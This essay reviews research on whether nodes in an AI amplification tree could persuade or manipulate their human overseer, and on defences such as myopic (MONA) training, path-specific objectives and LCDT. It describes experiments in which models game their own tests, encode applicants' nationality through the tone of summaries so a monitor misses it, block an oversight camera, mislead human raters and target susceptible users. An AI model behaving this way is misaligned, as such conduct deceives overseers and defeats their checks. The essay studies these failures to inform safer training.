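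Wei Dai accepted that he had misunderstood what Christiano meant by "corrigible" and added a correction to his post. He also pointed out that Christiano's list of corrigible behaviour includes helping people make better decisions and stay in control, which seems to require understanding them nearly as well as a person would.

Christiano's reply answers the objection that literal nodes can't be corrigible, but it offers little support for keeping nodes ignorant as a defence against persuasion. If amplification works as he hopes, the tree will learn to model H, including what soothes H. Ignorance might protect H in the early rounds. After that, H's protection depends on the core continuing to avoid incorrigible aims, which it could by then pursue more skilfully.

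One commenter described a trade-off in how much information nodes receive. If they receive plenty, the tree may be competent but try to subvert its user. If they receive very little, it may have no such aims but be too incompetent to produce good results. The commenter didn't know whether any amount in between would be both safe and useful enough.

### Cutting the path through the overseer

Another proposal lets a node have information about H but removes its incentive to use it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of the world delicate if it is easy to manipulate and its desired state is hard to specify. A person's political beliefs are one example. Farquhar and colleagues would remove any incentive to change those beliefs, rather than try to write a reward for the right ones.

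Suppose H's rating of an answer depends on the information in it and on how wary H feels after reading it. Each arrow below means that one thing affects another:

```
answer ---> information H can use ---> rating
answer -X-> H's wariness -----------> rating
```

In ordinary training, both paths lead from the answer to the rating, so the node has a control incentive on H's wariness as well as on the information. The path-specific objective cuts the arrow marked X. It would also cut any arrow from the information to H's wariness, since the node could otherwise influence H by that route. The node then receives the rating H would have given if H's wariness had been the same as after some default answer. If a is the node's answer, ā the default answer and Z H's wariness, the objective is the expected value of

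U(a, Z(ā))

instead of U(a, Z(a)).

In the invented example below, the default answer is a plain list of documents, after which H's wariness lowers any rating by 0.2.

| Answer | Value of the information | Effect of H's actual mood | Ordinary rating | Rating with the default mood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the 1987 survey | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Soothes H | 0.7 | +0.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Ordinary training favours the soothing answer, while the path-specific objective favours the one that mentions the survey.

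To use this objective, the trainers have to estimate what H's wariness would have been. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trustworthy default policy, applying a rule for how the delicate state usually changes, or holding that state at its starting value. Over more than one step, experiments alone can't generally identify the effect along the chosen paths, so the trainers need a simulation or extra assumptions. They therefore need a good model of H, even though the objective is meant to stop the node from exploiting one.

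The trainers also have to decide what counts as delicate. An informative answer helps H by changing what H believes about the crossing. The diagram separates mood from information, but true and false beliefs affect the rating along the same path. If the trainers treat those beliefs as delicate, the node gains nothing by telling H about the survey. If they don't, the node can still gain by making H believe that the crossing is safe, whether or not it is.

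Removing an agent's incentive to influence something doesn't stop the agent from taking advantage of a change that happens anyway. In a small test, Farquhar and colleagues had an agent try to reach an ice-cream before it melted. A person stood on the shortest path, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushed the person into the river and took the short path for a reward of 10. An agent with the path-specific objective took the long way round for a reward of 1. But when the researchers made this second agent act at random a tenth of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short path. Similarly, a node might avoid making H less careful but still take advantage if H became careless anyway.

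The node may also persuade H by accident. Farquhar and colleagues' method is safe only if the delicate state is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare this to a puzzle box that opens when someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people hear arguments from many directions. This argument applies less to H, who hears about the tram line mainly from the tree.

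The researchers tested this in a simulation of systems that recommend articles to ten types of user. The users became more interested in whatever topics they saw. The researchers treated the users' preferences as delicate, but not their loyalty to the service, because earning loyalty with good recommendations seemed acceptable. The path-specific objective slowed the change in preferences with little loss of accuracy, and added less than 15 per cent to the training time. It didn't stop the change. Even random recommendations altered preferences somewhat, and accurate ones altered them faster because users saw the same topics more often.

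Something similar could happen with the risk node. Suppose H values short answers because they save time, and the trainers leave this path in place. The node learns to be brief, and the shortest answer omits the survey. H relaxes after reading the answer, even though nothing in the training rewards the node for calming H.

### Acting as if nobody can be influenced

Causal decision theory (CDT) tells an agent to choose the action with the best expected effects. In *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, Hubinger and Shimi (2021) propose a version called "lonely" CDT, or LCDT, in which the agent assumes when it decides that its action can't affect any other agent's decisions or its own later ones. For those decisions, it uses what it would have expected beforehand, so it ignores any effect its action would have through them.

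An LCDT agent therefore has no reason to deceive anyone to change what they do. It also makes no effort to hide bad aims until training is over, because it doesn't believe its overseers will respond to its behaviour. Hubinger and Shimi hope such aims would then show up in training, where people could catch them.

If the risk node used LCDT, it would expect the same rating from H whatever it wrote, so it would have no reason to soothe H, but also no reason to mention the survey. Hubinger and Shimi admit that an LCDT agent couldn't ask a person to open a door. They would use it as a simulator that predicts what a tree of people consulting one another would answer. In an amplification tree, LCDT could therefore suit a node that imitates H's answers, but not one that works for H's approval.

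The node's world model also has to label which parts of the world are agents. If it represents H as a mechanism in which no single component counts as an agent, LCDT doesn't cut any causal links to H, and the node can still plan to deceive H. Hubinger and Shimi hope that a capable model would learn to recognize agents by itself, because so much human writing is about them.

One commenter illustrated an odd consequence of LCDT with an agent that burns someone's kite. The agent knows that the kite is gone, but it has to keep expecting the person to fly it left or right with the same probabilities as before. Almost every action changes what somebody else can do, so the commenter argued that an LCDT agent must either believe it affects nothing or hold contradictory beliefs. A defender of LCDT accepted the contradiction because it arises only when the agent makes a decision, and the agent can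 still learn accurately the rest of the time.

In another example, an agent that can predict which of two buttons a person will press could swap the wires so that the person's choice has the effect the agent wants. This changes what the choice does without influencing the choice itself. A node could do much the same by changing which tram plan the approval form refers to, while leaving H's decision alone.

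### Enforcing ignorance in current models

Language models learn from text that people wrote for other people, much of it meant to persuade. A node built on such a model can already predict how officials react to bad news. To prevent this, developers would have to filter the relevant text out of the training data or make the model unlearn it afterwards.

In *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* (2021), Christiano considered hiding this kind of information from a model trained to answer questions. He worried that the model might learn to predict what a human would say instead of answering honestly. If it knew too little about humans or its training to make that prediction, it might answer honestly. But answering questions teaches a model how people see the world, so hiding other information can't prevent every version of the problem. Christiano was also uneasy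 about relying on "security through obscurity", where safety depends on keeping a fixed set of facts from a system that keeps getting smarter.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) showed that filtering training data can work for a narrow subject. The researchers removed text about dangerous biology from the data, then trained language models on it from scratch. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training on the subject, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. Filtering held up more than ten times as well as methods applied after training. But the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

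Knowledge of how people react would be much harder to filter out than knowledge of pathogens. A developer can remove papers about pathogens and keep most of the text, but almost any novel, email or news report shows how people respond to one another. Nodes may also relearn from the tree what the filter removed, because H's questions reveal what H is worried about, and a node that can look up H's earlier decisions can see which reports H accepted.

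Ratings are another source of persuasion. If soothing answers earn higher ratings, reinforcement learning makes them more common even if the node doesn't model why H likes them. Keeping a node from modelling H rules out persuasion based on such a model, but training can still find persuasive answers by trial and error.

Training can also make a model more aware of its overseers. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, trained models not to take covert actions such as secretly breaking rules or withholding information. For OpenAI's o3, the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. The trained models also mentioned more often in their reasoning that somebody might be testing them, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness caused part of the improvement.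 Models could know that somebody is watching without knowing what that person finds soothing, but developers who want a node to remain ignorant of H would have to prevent it from learning either.

Withholding information about H is most practical for nodes whose work doesn't involve people and whose answers H never reads, such as one that checks a load calculation. The node that writes the final summary needs information about what H is deciding and might misunderstand, and it also has the best opportunity to persuade H.

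## What experiments show about persuasion under step-by-step training

The summary a node writes for H can influence both the rating it receives and what H does next. Myopic training should remove the incentive for the second kind of influence. To see how trained models behave, Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three small environments.

In the two environments that use language models, the agents in both groups received the same rewards at each step. The groups differed only in whether a later reward also reinforced earlier actions.

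### Tests that a model writes for its own code

A developer who can't judge a program directly might ask the AI to write the tests as well as the code. Farquhar and colleagues built a two-step version of this with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. In the first step, the model reads a programming problem and writes ten tests, each pairing an input with the output a correct program should give. A copy of the model that training doesn't change rates whether each test is valid and correct, but it isn't told to check whether the tests cover the whole problem. In the second step, the model writes the program and is rewarded for the share of its own tests that the program passes.

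Suppose the problem is to count the even numbers in a list. A test that supplies an empty list and expects zero is correct, but if all ten tests are like this, a program that always returns zero passes every one.

Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to cheat in this way. Over ten training runs, it earned high rewards on its own tests but did badly on tests the researchers had held back. In ten runs with MONA, the model earned less measured reward but did better on the held-back tests. The researchers confirmed that the MONA agents had also tried the cheating strategy during training, but MONA hadn't reinforced it.

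Something similar could happen in an amplification tree if nodes suggest the criteria H uses to judge later answers. One node might propose that a river crossing is acceptable if its design follows current standards, and the next might report that it does. Both could be true, and H would never ask about the soil survey.

The researchers had to adjust their setup to produce the effect. Gemini already solved such problems too well for training to improve it much, so they told it to act as a "bad programmer" and write an incorrect solution. They think this subtly affected what the model tried. In early versions of the task, the model tried to cheat so rarely that ordinary training also produced safe agents.

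The result also depends on the rater. Filan asked Lindner why MONA agents didn't settle on easy tests, which are just as correct as hard ones. Lindner thinks the rater slightly preferred more comprehensive tests even though its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team never tried a rater that scored correctness alone.

### A summary that sways the decision

The loan environment is closer to the tram example, because the agent summarizes a case and then decides it from the summary alone. The agent, Gemini 1.5 Flash, reads an invented loan application with details such as the applicant's income, expenses, job and nationality. It summarizes the relevant factors without recommending a decision. A frozen copy of the model scores this summary from 0 to 10 for any reference to nationality, however indirect, and the agent loses up to one point depending on the score. In the second step,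 the agent accepts or rejects the application. It gains a point if its decision matches the correct answer in the data and loses one if it doesn't.

The researchers built the data so that using nationality would pay. Whether income exceeds expenses predicts the correct answer 70 per cent of the time, while nationality predicts it every time. An agent that relies on income and expenses can therefore average at most

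0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

In five runs of ordinary training, the agents scored almost perfectly, although the monitor rarely found a reference to nationality. In five runs with MONA, they scored about 0.4.

To check that nationality caused the difference, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application, kept the correct answer the same, and scored the agents again. The data contained two nationalities, so an agent that relied entirely on nationality would get every decision wrong, and its average score would fall from 1 to −1. An agent that relied on income and expenses would score the same as before. The ordinary agents' scores fell sharply, but the MONA agents' scores didn't.

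The ordinary agents had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, presenting the same facts more or less favourably. The monitor's penalty may not have been why they hid it, though it seemed so at first. The team later discovered that it had accidentally reversed the penalty in one experiment, so that agents gained points for mentioning nationality, and the results were almost the same. The researchers suspect that Gemini's earlier safety training had already made it unlikely to mention nationality openly. A node might therefore learn to slant its summaries even if nobody penalizes it for arguing a case openly.

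MONA's success here may not hold under stronger training, because the agent still earns a reward in the second step for picking up any trace of nationality that reaches the summary by accident. Lindner guessed that stronger training on that step might bring the effect back. He thinks such accidents are more likely when the summary has to carry only one bit of information, as it did here.

MONA also never rewarded the agent for including useful facts in the summary. The agent still did well because the applications were short and the summaries had no length limit, so it could repeat nearly everything. Lindner expects it to do worse with long documents and short summaries. The overseer could then also rate whether a summary contains everything relevant, which in the tram example would mean noticing that the survey is missing.

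### When a good outcome earns the approval

In ordinary training, the same model writes the summary and reads it, so a private code can develop between the two steps. This is closer to collusion than to persuasion, since H has never learned any code.

In a further experiment, a frozen model read each summary and made the final loan decision in place of the agent. The score of that decision became the approval for the summary. Training was still myopic, but the agents quickly learned to present the facts so that the frozen model's decisions depended on the applicant's nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the decisions changed too.

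Some invented numbers show why one step was enough. Suppose an applicant earns more than they spend, but the correct answer in the data is to reject them. After a neutral summary, the frozen model accepts the applicant 80 per cent of the time, so the summary's average reward is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. After a doubtful-sounding summary, the model accepts 40 per cent of the time, so the average reward is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Training on the summary alone therefore reinforces the doubtful tone.

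This is the MONA experiment most relevant to persuasion. The frozen model, like H, wasn't trained with the writer, yet the tone of a summary still changes its decision. If trainers scored each node by how well H's final answer did, H would be in the frozen model's position.

One difference is that the slanted summaries moved the frozen model toward answers that the data counted as correct. The researchers objected because nationality was used, not because the decisions were wrong. If trainers could score H's decisions against the truth, a node would at least learn to sway H toward the truth. For most questions people would put to a tree, trainers couldn't do this and would have to use something like H's satisfaction instead.

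The experiment illustrates the fourth of Farquhar and colleagues' six ways of building approval, which the table lists roughly from safest to least safe.

| | What H's approval of a step depends on | Results in the coding and loan tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | H's forecast of how the step would help if H finished the task | No test |
| 2 | H's forecast of how useful the step will be if the agent continues | Agents did not learn the hack in either task |
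| 3 | The forecast of a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | No test |
| 4 | The score after H finishes the task, in a simulation or in reality | Agents learned the hack in the loan task, with a frozen model in H's place |
| 5 | The score after the AI finishes the task in a simulation | No test |
| 6 | All the later rewards from the real task | Same as ordinary training, where agents learned the hack in both tasks |

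The first three depend on what somebody expects, and the last three on what happened in a simulation or in reality. The experiments show hacking in the second group and none in the first, but each task is small, and a forecaster who predicts H's reactions well enough could make the difference between the groups less clear.

### Blocking the camera

The third environment is a toy world for studying longer plans. An agent moves around a four-by-four grid with two blocks and a hole. It gets a reward of 1 for each block it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for all other steps. The researchers want it to push in only one block, and a camera watching the hole ends the episode when that block goes in. But if the agent first pushes a block in front of the camera, the episode continues after the first block goes in, and the agent can push in the second to almost double its total reward.

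The researchers calculated the best behaviour for agents that optimize from 1 to 50 steps ahead. For approval, they used the future reward that an expert that pushes in only one block would earn from each position. Blocking the camera doesn't help this expert, so an agent gets no extra approval for doing it. The agent that optimized one step ahead behaved as intended. Agents began to block the camera once they looked far enough ahead to connect that move with the later reward.

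The researchers then added random errors to the approval. Agents that looked one step ahead failed more often, but looking somewhat further ahead made up for the errors. Even with large errors, the agent did the task well and left the camera alone at some horizons, which Lindner recalled as about 5 to 15 steps. Without any approval, the agent had to look further ahead to solve the task at all, though it hacked less than an agent with very inaccurate approval.

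Lindner was surprised by how little the errors mattered, but he called random noise a "pretty benign" kind of error. A systematic bias could be worse if it rewarded moves that prepare a hack, and he considers it an open question whether real approval would have such a bias. This limits what the result shows about persuasion, since a node persuades H by exploiting predictable errors, not random ones.

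The researchers repeated the comparison with a neural network. Ordinary training led to hacking in two of three runs, while MONA led to the intended behaviour. They also used MONA to train an agent that began by always blocking the camera, and this agent unlearned the habit about as fast as a new agent learned the task. This tested whether MONA might have looked safe only because its agents rarely came across the hack. A language model is trained on a great deal of persuasive writing before it becomes a node, so trainers may also need to remove habits it already has.

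### Approval from a learned judge

Developers can calculate an expert's future reward exactly only in toy worlds. Elsewhere, they would probably train a model to predict what a good overseer would approve of. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, by the independent researcher Nathan Heath, tests this approach in the camera environment. It compares exact approval with noisy approval, deliberately misspecified approval and two kinds of learned approval.

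| Training | Agent hacks | Agent behaves as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

Heath took the first two rows from data that the MONA team had released, so they confirm the published contrast but are not a new replication. For the learned approval, he trained two simple classifiers on sample moves. One estimates the probability that a move is part of intended behaviour, and the other estimates the probability that it is part of a hack. The approval is the first probability minus the second. For the second kind of learned approval, he also calibrated the probabilities, adjusting them to match how often each behaviour occurred.

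None of the agents with learned approval returned to frequent hacking, but even the best one seldom completed the task. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. He trained agents for between 768 and 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most configurations only once. Longer training might make the agents competent or bring the hacking back.

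The classifiers also have an advantage that H wouldn't have, because they learned from examples of hacking that someone had already identified. MONA is supposed to work when the overseer can't recognize hacking. A program can check whether a block covers a camera, but a trainer building the same kind of judge for persuasion would first have to decide which summaries had persuaded H and which had informed H.

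### Persuasion within one answer

These experiments show that myopic training can remove plans that span several steps, at least in small environments. But in all of them a model or a formula supplied the approval, so there was no person to persuade. Farquhar and colleagues also say that MONA can't prevent sycophancy, in which a chatbot tells users what they already believe instead of the truth.

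Farquhar and colleagues' coding task also allowed a hack within one step. The model sometimes wrote a program that recognized each test input and returned the expected output without solving the problem. The researchers discouraged this by penalizing long programs, which worked because someone had recognized the trick and because the trick made programs longer. A length penalty may not discourage persuasion, since a persuasive answer may be shorter than an honest one. For single-step hacks in general, the researchers recommend combining MONA with other methods, such as scalable oversight, which aims to make overseers better at telling good behaviour from bad.

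Research on chatbots shows more clearly what happens within one answer. Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's ratings of their responses. Lindner described it to Filan as "kind of MONA already", because developers typically optimize one response at a time. If a task consists of one answer and H's rating is the only reward, there are no later rewards to exclude. MONA then has the same objective as ordinary training, so it can't make the answer any less persuasive.

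In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues tested how models trained this way affect people's judgment. Participants had a few minutes to judge answers to questions about long texts or solutions to programming problems. After the training, the models were better at convincing participants but no better at the tasks. Participants' rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs. The models had learned to support wrong answers with selected or invented evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the checks people tended to run.

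Nobody had asked these models to mislead anyone, and the risk node could likewise learn to soothe H because soothing answers earn higher ratings. But Wen's participants worked under time pressure and without AI assistants, while amplification would give H more time and more help. The study therefore shows what happens when the overseer is weak, but not how much assistance would have reduced the errors.

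In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate users who responded well to manipulation. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify them and behaved normally with everyone else. Safety training and screening by another model helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others.

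Manipulation aimed at so few users is easy to miss. If 2 per cent of users are susceptible and a reviewer reads 30 conversations at random, there is a 55 per cent chance that none involves a susceptible user. A tree may have only one overseer, but H's attention varies. A node could answer honestly about costs, which H understands, and give H false reassurance about soil, which H knows less about. Hiding H's identity from the node wouldn't prevent this if the node could infer from the question what H doesn't know.

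Both studies used models that are now old, and more capable models may persuade better. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and almost three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. These systems were meant to persuade, so the result doesn't show how often a node would learn to persuade by itself. But it weakens one defence of amplification, which is that a very capable human assistant could influence an operator just as much.

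### Helping the overseer judge one answer

A reader of the post in which Farquhar and colleagues introduced MONA asked whether step-by-step training would produce an agent whose actions look good to its overseer but accomplish nothing. Shah replied that he expected a fairly weak agent to be inefficient instead. For example, if an agent is booking a restaurant table and the overseer carelessly approves a click on the menu, the overseer will see the wrong page and approve going back.

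A missing survey doesn't show up on the next page in this way, so H would have no reason to send the risk node back.

Trainers can also choose how long a step is. Lindner would choose the longest step in which the model can't cause catastrophic harm or set up a plan that people can't recover from. A research agent might work for an hour before somebody assesses its approach, instead of working for a day and being judged on the result. Filan pointed out that the right length also depends on how long the AI needs to corrupt its overseer. For sycophancy that is "not very long", and one sentence may be enough.

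Another option is to show H the simulated consequences of an answer before H rates it. Farquhar and colleagues discuss a 2025 proposal by Liang and colleagues to reduce sycophancy this way. In the tram example, H would read the soothing answer, see a simulation in which the crossing costs twice as much, and probably give the answer a lower rating.

But the approval would then depend on an outcome, as it did in the loan experiment where the hack returned. A node could gain by steering the simulation toward a result that looks good to H. Trainers would reduce persuasion within an answer but risk encouraging manipulation through the answer's consequences. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to keep outcomes out of the approval and give the overseer more help in judging each step.

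One participant in the discussion sketched how that help might work. A person compares two possible next steps while AI debaters point out problems, for example that an insightful-sounding step only repeats an earlier one. The person prefers several steps that make sense to one leap that doesn't, even if the leap is correct. A judge model learns to imitate the person's choices, and its scores are used as the approval. The participant accepted that the scheme works only if the person and the debaters together are hard to fool, but argued that it's easier to fool someone about the result of a weeks-long task than about one step.

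That comparison seems right when a long task gives the AI time to shape what the person sees. For the risk node, the advantage is smaller because the misleading sentence is already in the step under review. Debaters would help if one of them had access to the survey and a reason to mention it.

### What step-by-step approval costs

MONA keeps an agent from learning strategies whose value the overseer can't see in advance, including both harmful strategies and very good ones. The agent will also usually earn less measured reward than one trained to maximize that reward.

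A lower measured reward doesn't always mean worse performance. In the coding task, the MONA agents got less reward than the ordinary agents but wrote better programs, because much of the ordinary agents' reward came from easy tests. If the reward is H's satisfaction, some of the reward that MONA gives up may come from persuasion. But where the reward is accurate, as in a game with a clear winner, giving up reward makes the agent weaker.

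How much weaker a MONA agent is than an ordinarily trained one depends on the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a perfectly trained MONA agent is optimal if the approval of each action equals the reward that would follow under the best possible behaviour. Real overseers don't know those values. Filan suggested measuring the gap by training a Go program on approval from another program that plays like a strong amateur, and seeing how far the first surpasses the second. Lindner liked the idea. He expects MONA to go well beyond human ability, perhaps far enough to automate alignment research, but he doesn't claim that it could match the best results of ordinary training with an accurate reward.

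Collecting approval also takes more work, since somebody has to assess each step instead of one result. Lindner thinks MONA may offset some of this extra work because it rewards good first steps immediately. The agent then explores from better positions and can learn from less data.

When Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of early 2025, they assumed developers could still detect reward hacking and correct it before it did serious harm. In the discussion, Shah added that there wasn't much serious reward hacking at the time. Farquhar and colleagues expect both conditions to weaken as systems become more capable. They also make an exception for developers who can't accept even a low rate of disguised failures and don't trust their monitor to catch them all. They warn that training against a weak monitor is like treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which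 leaves the resistant bacteria alive.

An amplification tree that advises H on important decisions may well fall under this exception, because persuasion is a disguised failure and H is the monitor. Trainers would then have reason to accept MONA's drawbacks for tasks in which one answer can prepare H for the next. For a node that gives H a single answer, they would instead have to work on making H better informed.

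## Whether limits on each node limit the whole tree

The way the tree splits questions and chooses among answers can sway H as much as any single node could, even if all four defences work. In that case, H rates every answer before its consequences are known, training reinforces each step only for its own rating, the reasoning inside each node is sound, and no node has information about what H finds soothing, but H still reads an answer that many nodes produced together.

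When Wei Dai pressed Christiano in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* on whether a system with good parts must itself be good, Christiano wrote that "a giant organization made of aligned agents can be unaligned", where aligned means trying to do what the user wants. He added that a long computation that an aligned person starts can also be unaligned. He hopes to show by induction that each round of amplification preserves alignment, but he grants that the argument isn't trivial and sees two ways to repair it. Developers could require each model to have a property stronger than alignment that survives amplification, or they could change the structure of amplification.

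Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* offers a candidate for the stronger property, which he calls ascription universality. Roughly, a question-answering system is universal in this sense if it is better informed than any simpler computation. If some process inside the tree were steering H, a universal tree would have whatever information that process was using and could tell H about it. Christiano believes the alignment of amplification largely depends on whether a tree of people has this property, which depends on whether a large enough team can follow every kind of reasoning that works.

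Whom each node serves also matters. Christiano usually imagines a node that is corrigible toward whoever asked its question, which in a deep tree is another node. So a node near the bottom may faithfully serve an asker that is preparing something to reassure H. Christiano later said he was less convinced that corrigibility is the right concept for what happens inside the tree, though he still thought it was a good way to describe how the finished system should behave.

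### Two innocent questions

Christiano's *Universality and security amplification* uses two innocent-looking questions to show how a pair of nodes can resist correction even though neither has that goal. One node describes what the user wants, and the other works out which behaviour is best according to that description.

Suppose the description says that H wants the tram line open as early as possible, but there is a 30 per cent chance that H would rather wait for a new soil survey. The second node compares submitting the plan at once with first asking H whether the description is right. Submitting at once scores 100 against the description. Asking also scores 100 if H confirms the description, but only 40 if H corrects it and delays the line, so its average is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 40 = 82. The node therefore recommends not asking. If the options are instead scored by what H really wants, with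 100 for the right plan and 0 for the wrong one, submitting at once averages 70 and asking averages 100.

Saunders suggested that the danger comes from a mismatch between the two nodes. The second node can identify a downside to asking only because it has information the first node left out, that H might disagree with the description. On this reading, the pair is safe if both nodes have the same model of the user, if the first node has the better one, or if the second doesn't search very hard for the highest-scoring plan. Designers could try to match the nodes' models by giving both the same documents. But the second node can send subquestions to other nodes, so the information it has depends on everything below it in the tree.

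Christiano thought the problem was the question. He doubted that asking what is best according to a description would ever be reliably safe, even with a very good model of the user and very mild optimization, so he reworded the question to ask what to do given a best guess about the user's values. Somebody acting on a guess has reason to find out if the guess is wrong, but learning that a fixed description is wrong doesn't change which plan is best according to it. In the tram example, the reworded question leads the node to make the second comparison, in which asking H is the better choice.

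Wei Dai had assumed that the description would already include some uncertainty. Christiano answered that the node must also treat the description as an attempt to describe the user's own values, so that what H says counts as evidence about those values. It also has to monitor its own planning. If it reasons that a meddlesome human must not be able to stop the plan, it should recognize that step as bad.

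The same rule could apply to persuasion. A node preparing H's summary would ask "What should I tell H, given what H seems to be deciding?" and never "Which summary will H be happiest with?" Christiano expected that following this rule would require a larger tree for the same performance, and he wasn't sure that a tree could do all its optimization this way. The people in the tree would also need more than good sense, because they would have to know which kinds of optimization cause trouble. Christiano's main hope was for theoretical progress in understanding that.

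Most of the limits on single nodes don't help here. The second node gets no reward from later events and may know no more about H than its question requires. H could catch the problem by reading that node's reasoning, where the drawback of asking H is stated plainly, but in a large tree H reads only a few nodes.

### Choosing among honest answers

Christiano says selection is another way a group of corrigible agents can go wrong. A group passes on some patterns and drops others, and he worries that a pattern that spreads well might become a powerful optimizer in its own right. H can be persuaded through selection even if no pattern becomes a powerful optimizer.

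Suppose 16 nodes write honest and equally good answers. H rates each with an independent error drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation s, so the ratings are right on average. The tree keeps the top-rated answer. Since the answers are equally good, the top one is simply the one with the largest error, and for n answers the average size of that error is

s × ∫ x · n φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

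where φ is the standard bell curve and Φ(x) is the share of it that lies below x. For 16 answers this comes to about 1.77s, and for 100 answers to about 2.51s. If every answer deserves 0.6 and s is 0.1, H will give the chosen answer about 0.78 in the first case and 0.85 in the second.

Part of the error may come from H's mood, which is unrelated to the answer. Suppose half the variance comes from mood and half from wording that would sway any reader. The wording of the chosen answer then raises its rating by 0.88s on average. This is persuasion, because the wording makes H more willing to accept the answer without improving it.

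Selection also helps when answers differ in quality. If quality varies as much as H's errors do, the top-rated of 16 answers is about 1.25s better than average, and H overrates it by about the same amount.

None of the four limits reduces this effect. Rating every answer separately still produces the ratings that the tree uses to select answers. Myopic training doesn't correct the effect, which appears before any training. The nodes' reasoning contains no plan to calm H, and the nodes don't need to know anything about H, because one of 16 drafts will be more soothing than the rest by chance.

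Rules about how the tree selects can reduce the effect. The table still assumes that wording accounts for half of the variance. It also assumes that several overseers would react to wording in the same way but have independent moods.

| Rule for choosing among 16 equally good answers | How much the raters overrate the choice | Part due to wording |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the answer H rates highest | 1.77s | 0.88s |
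| Pick at random from the 8 that H rates highest | 0.76s | 0.38s |
| Keep the answer with the best average from four overseers | 1.40s | 1.12s |
| Pick at random before anyone rates them | 0 | 0 |

Adding overseers reduces the total error but makes the choice more persuasive, because their moods largely cancel out and the choice depends more on the weakness they share. Picking at random avoids this but gives up the gain in quality.

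H might do better with a rule about questions. If H asks the tree to list every risk that any of the 16 answers mentions, a fact needs to appear only once to reach H. Suppose each honest answer has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning the 1987 survey. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7¹⁶, or 99.7 per cent. If H instead keeps only the most pleasing answer, and mentioning the survey makes an answer less pleasing, H will miss the survey more than 70 per cent of the time.

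Christiano thought security amplification and reliability amplification could probably solve the problem of selection inside a group. Security amplification splits up messages so that no node sees a whole attack. Reliability amplification combines agents that each misbehave on, say, one day in a million into a group that misbehaves on one day in a billion. It works because a large group is very unlikely to contain more than one bad member at a time. In the example above, all 16 nodes are honest, so there is no bad member to outvote.

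### Far-sighted plans from short-sighted nodes

If a tree repeats the selection, it becomes a search. Suppose the nodes write 16 variations on the winning answer, the tree keeps the best-rated one, and this repeats for five rounds. If each set inherits the previous winner's wording and varies as much as the first set did, the wording adds about 4.4s to the rating after 80 drafts. Only about one in five billion randomly written drafts would be that persuasive.

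Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, raised a stronger form of this worry in his 2018 critique of amplification. With enough nodes, the tree might run something like a genetic algorithm that searches for whatever the nodes approve of. If that search is much smarter than the nodes, he would expect it to manipulate them into approving.

Yudkowsky's wider argument borrows from the philosopher John Searle, who imagined a man in a room following written rules for handling Chinese characters. The room answers questions in Chinese, but the man doesn't understand a word. Yudkowsky accepts that a whole can understand what its parts don't, and he argues that the man therefore has no way to make the room order the food he likes. He applies the same reasoning to amplification. If kind people carry out the steps of a computer program by hand and nobody sees the overall picture, their kindness doesn't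 affect what the program does. Letting them refuse a step wouldn't help much, since they can't tell which steps serve a bad end.

Christiano had described to Yudkowsky a tree of roughly this kind, in which people work for one day each, pass on one another's phone numbers and never see the whole task. Yudkowsky asked how such a tree could invent Hessian-free optimization, an advanced method of training neural networks, if its members start the day knowing arithmetic and can learn only algebra by the end of it. Either the tree never invents the method, or its members carry out a computation they don't understand, in which case their good intentions don't govern how the tree uses the result.

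Yudkowsky also rejected the comparison with AlphaGo that supporters of amplification like to draw. AlphaGo's search stays aimed at winning because the rules of Go determine who has won. A tree that advises H about a tram line has no such outside standard, only the judgment of its members and of H.

Christiano agreed that aligned agents can together carry out unaligned optimization, and that this would put the scheme "back to square one". But he never claimed that a system inherits alignment from its parts. He thought misalignment results from particular optimization pressures, so the plan is to start with weak agents free of those pressures, combine them in ways that add ability without adding any, and repeat. At each step, the gap between the strongest trusted system and the next one stays small. He thought he and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether people can break demanding thought into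 pieces at all, and hoped to settle this by testing concrete tasks.

The selection example suggests that Christiano's reply is right but hard to put into practice. Keeping the top-rated answer is one of those pressures, and a designer who notices it can weaken it. But it looks like ordinary good practice, so designers may overlook it, and the induction fails if they overlook even one such pressure.

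A later discussion applied the argument to myopic training. One participant interpreted Yudkowsky as proposing a kind of conservation law, under which a plan that reliably achieves a distant outcome must come from reasoning about that outcome. On this view, if the individual nodes don't do that reasoning, the tree as a whole does, and the danger moves from the nodes to the tree.

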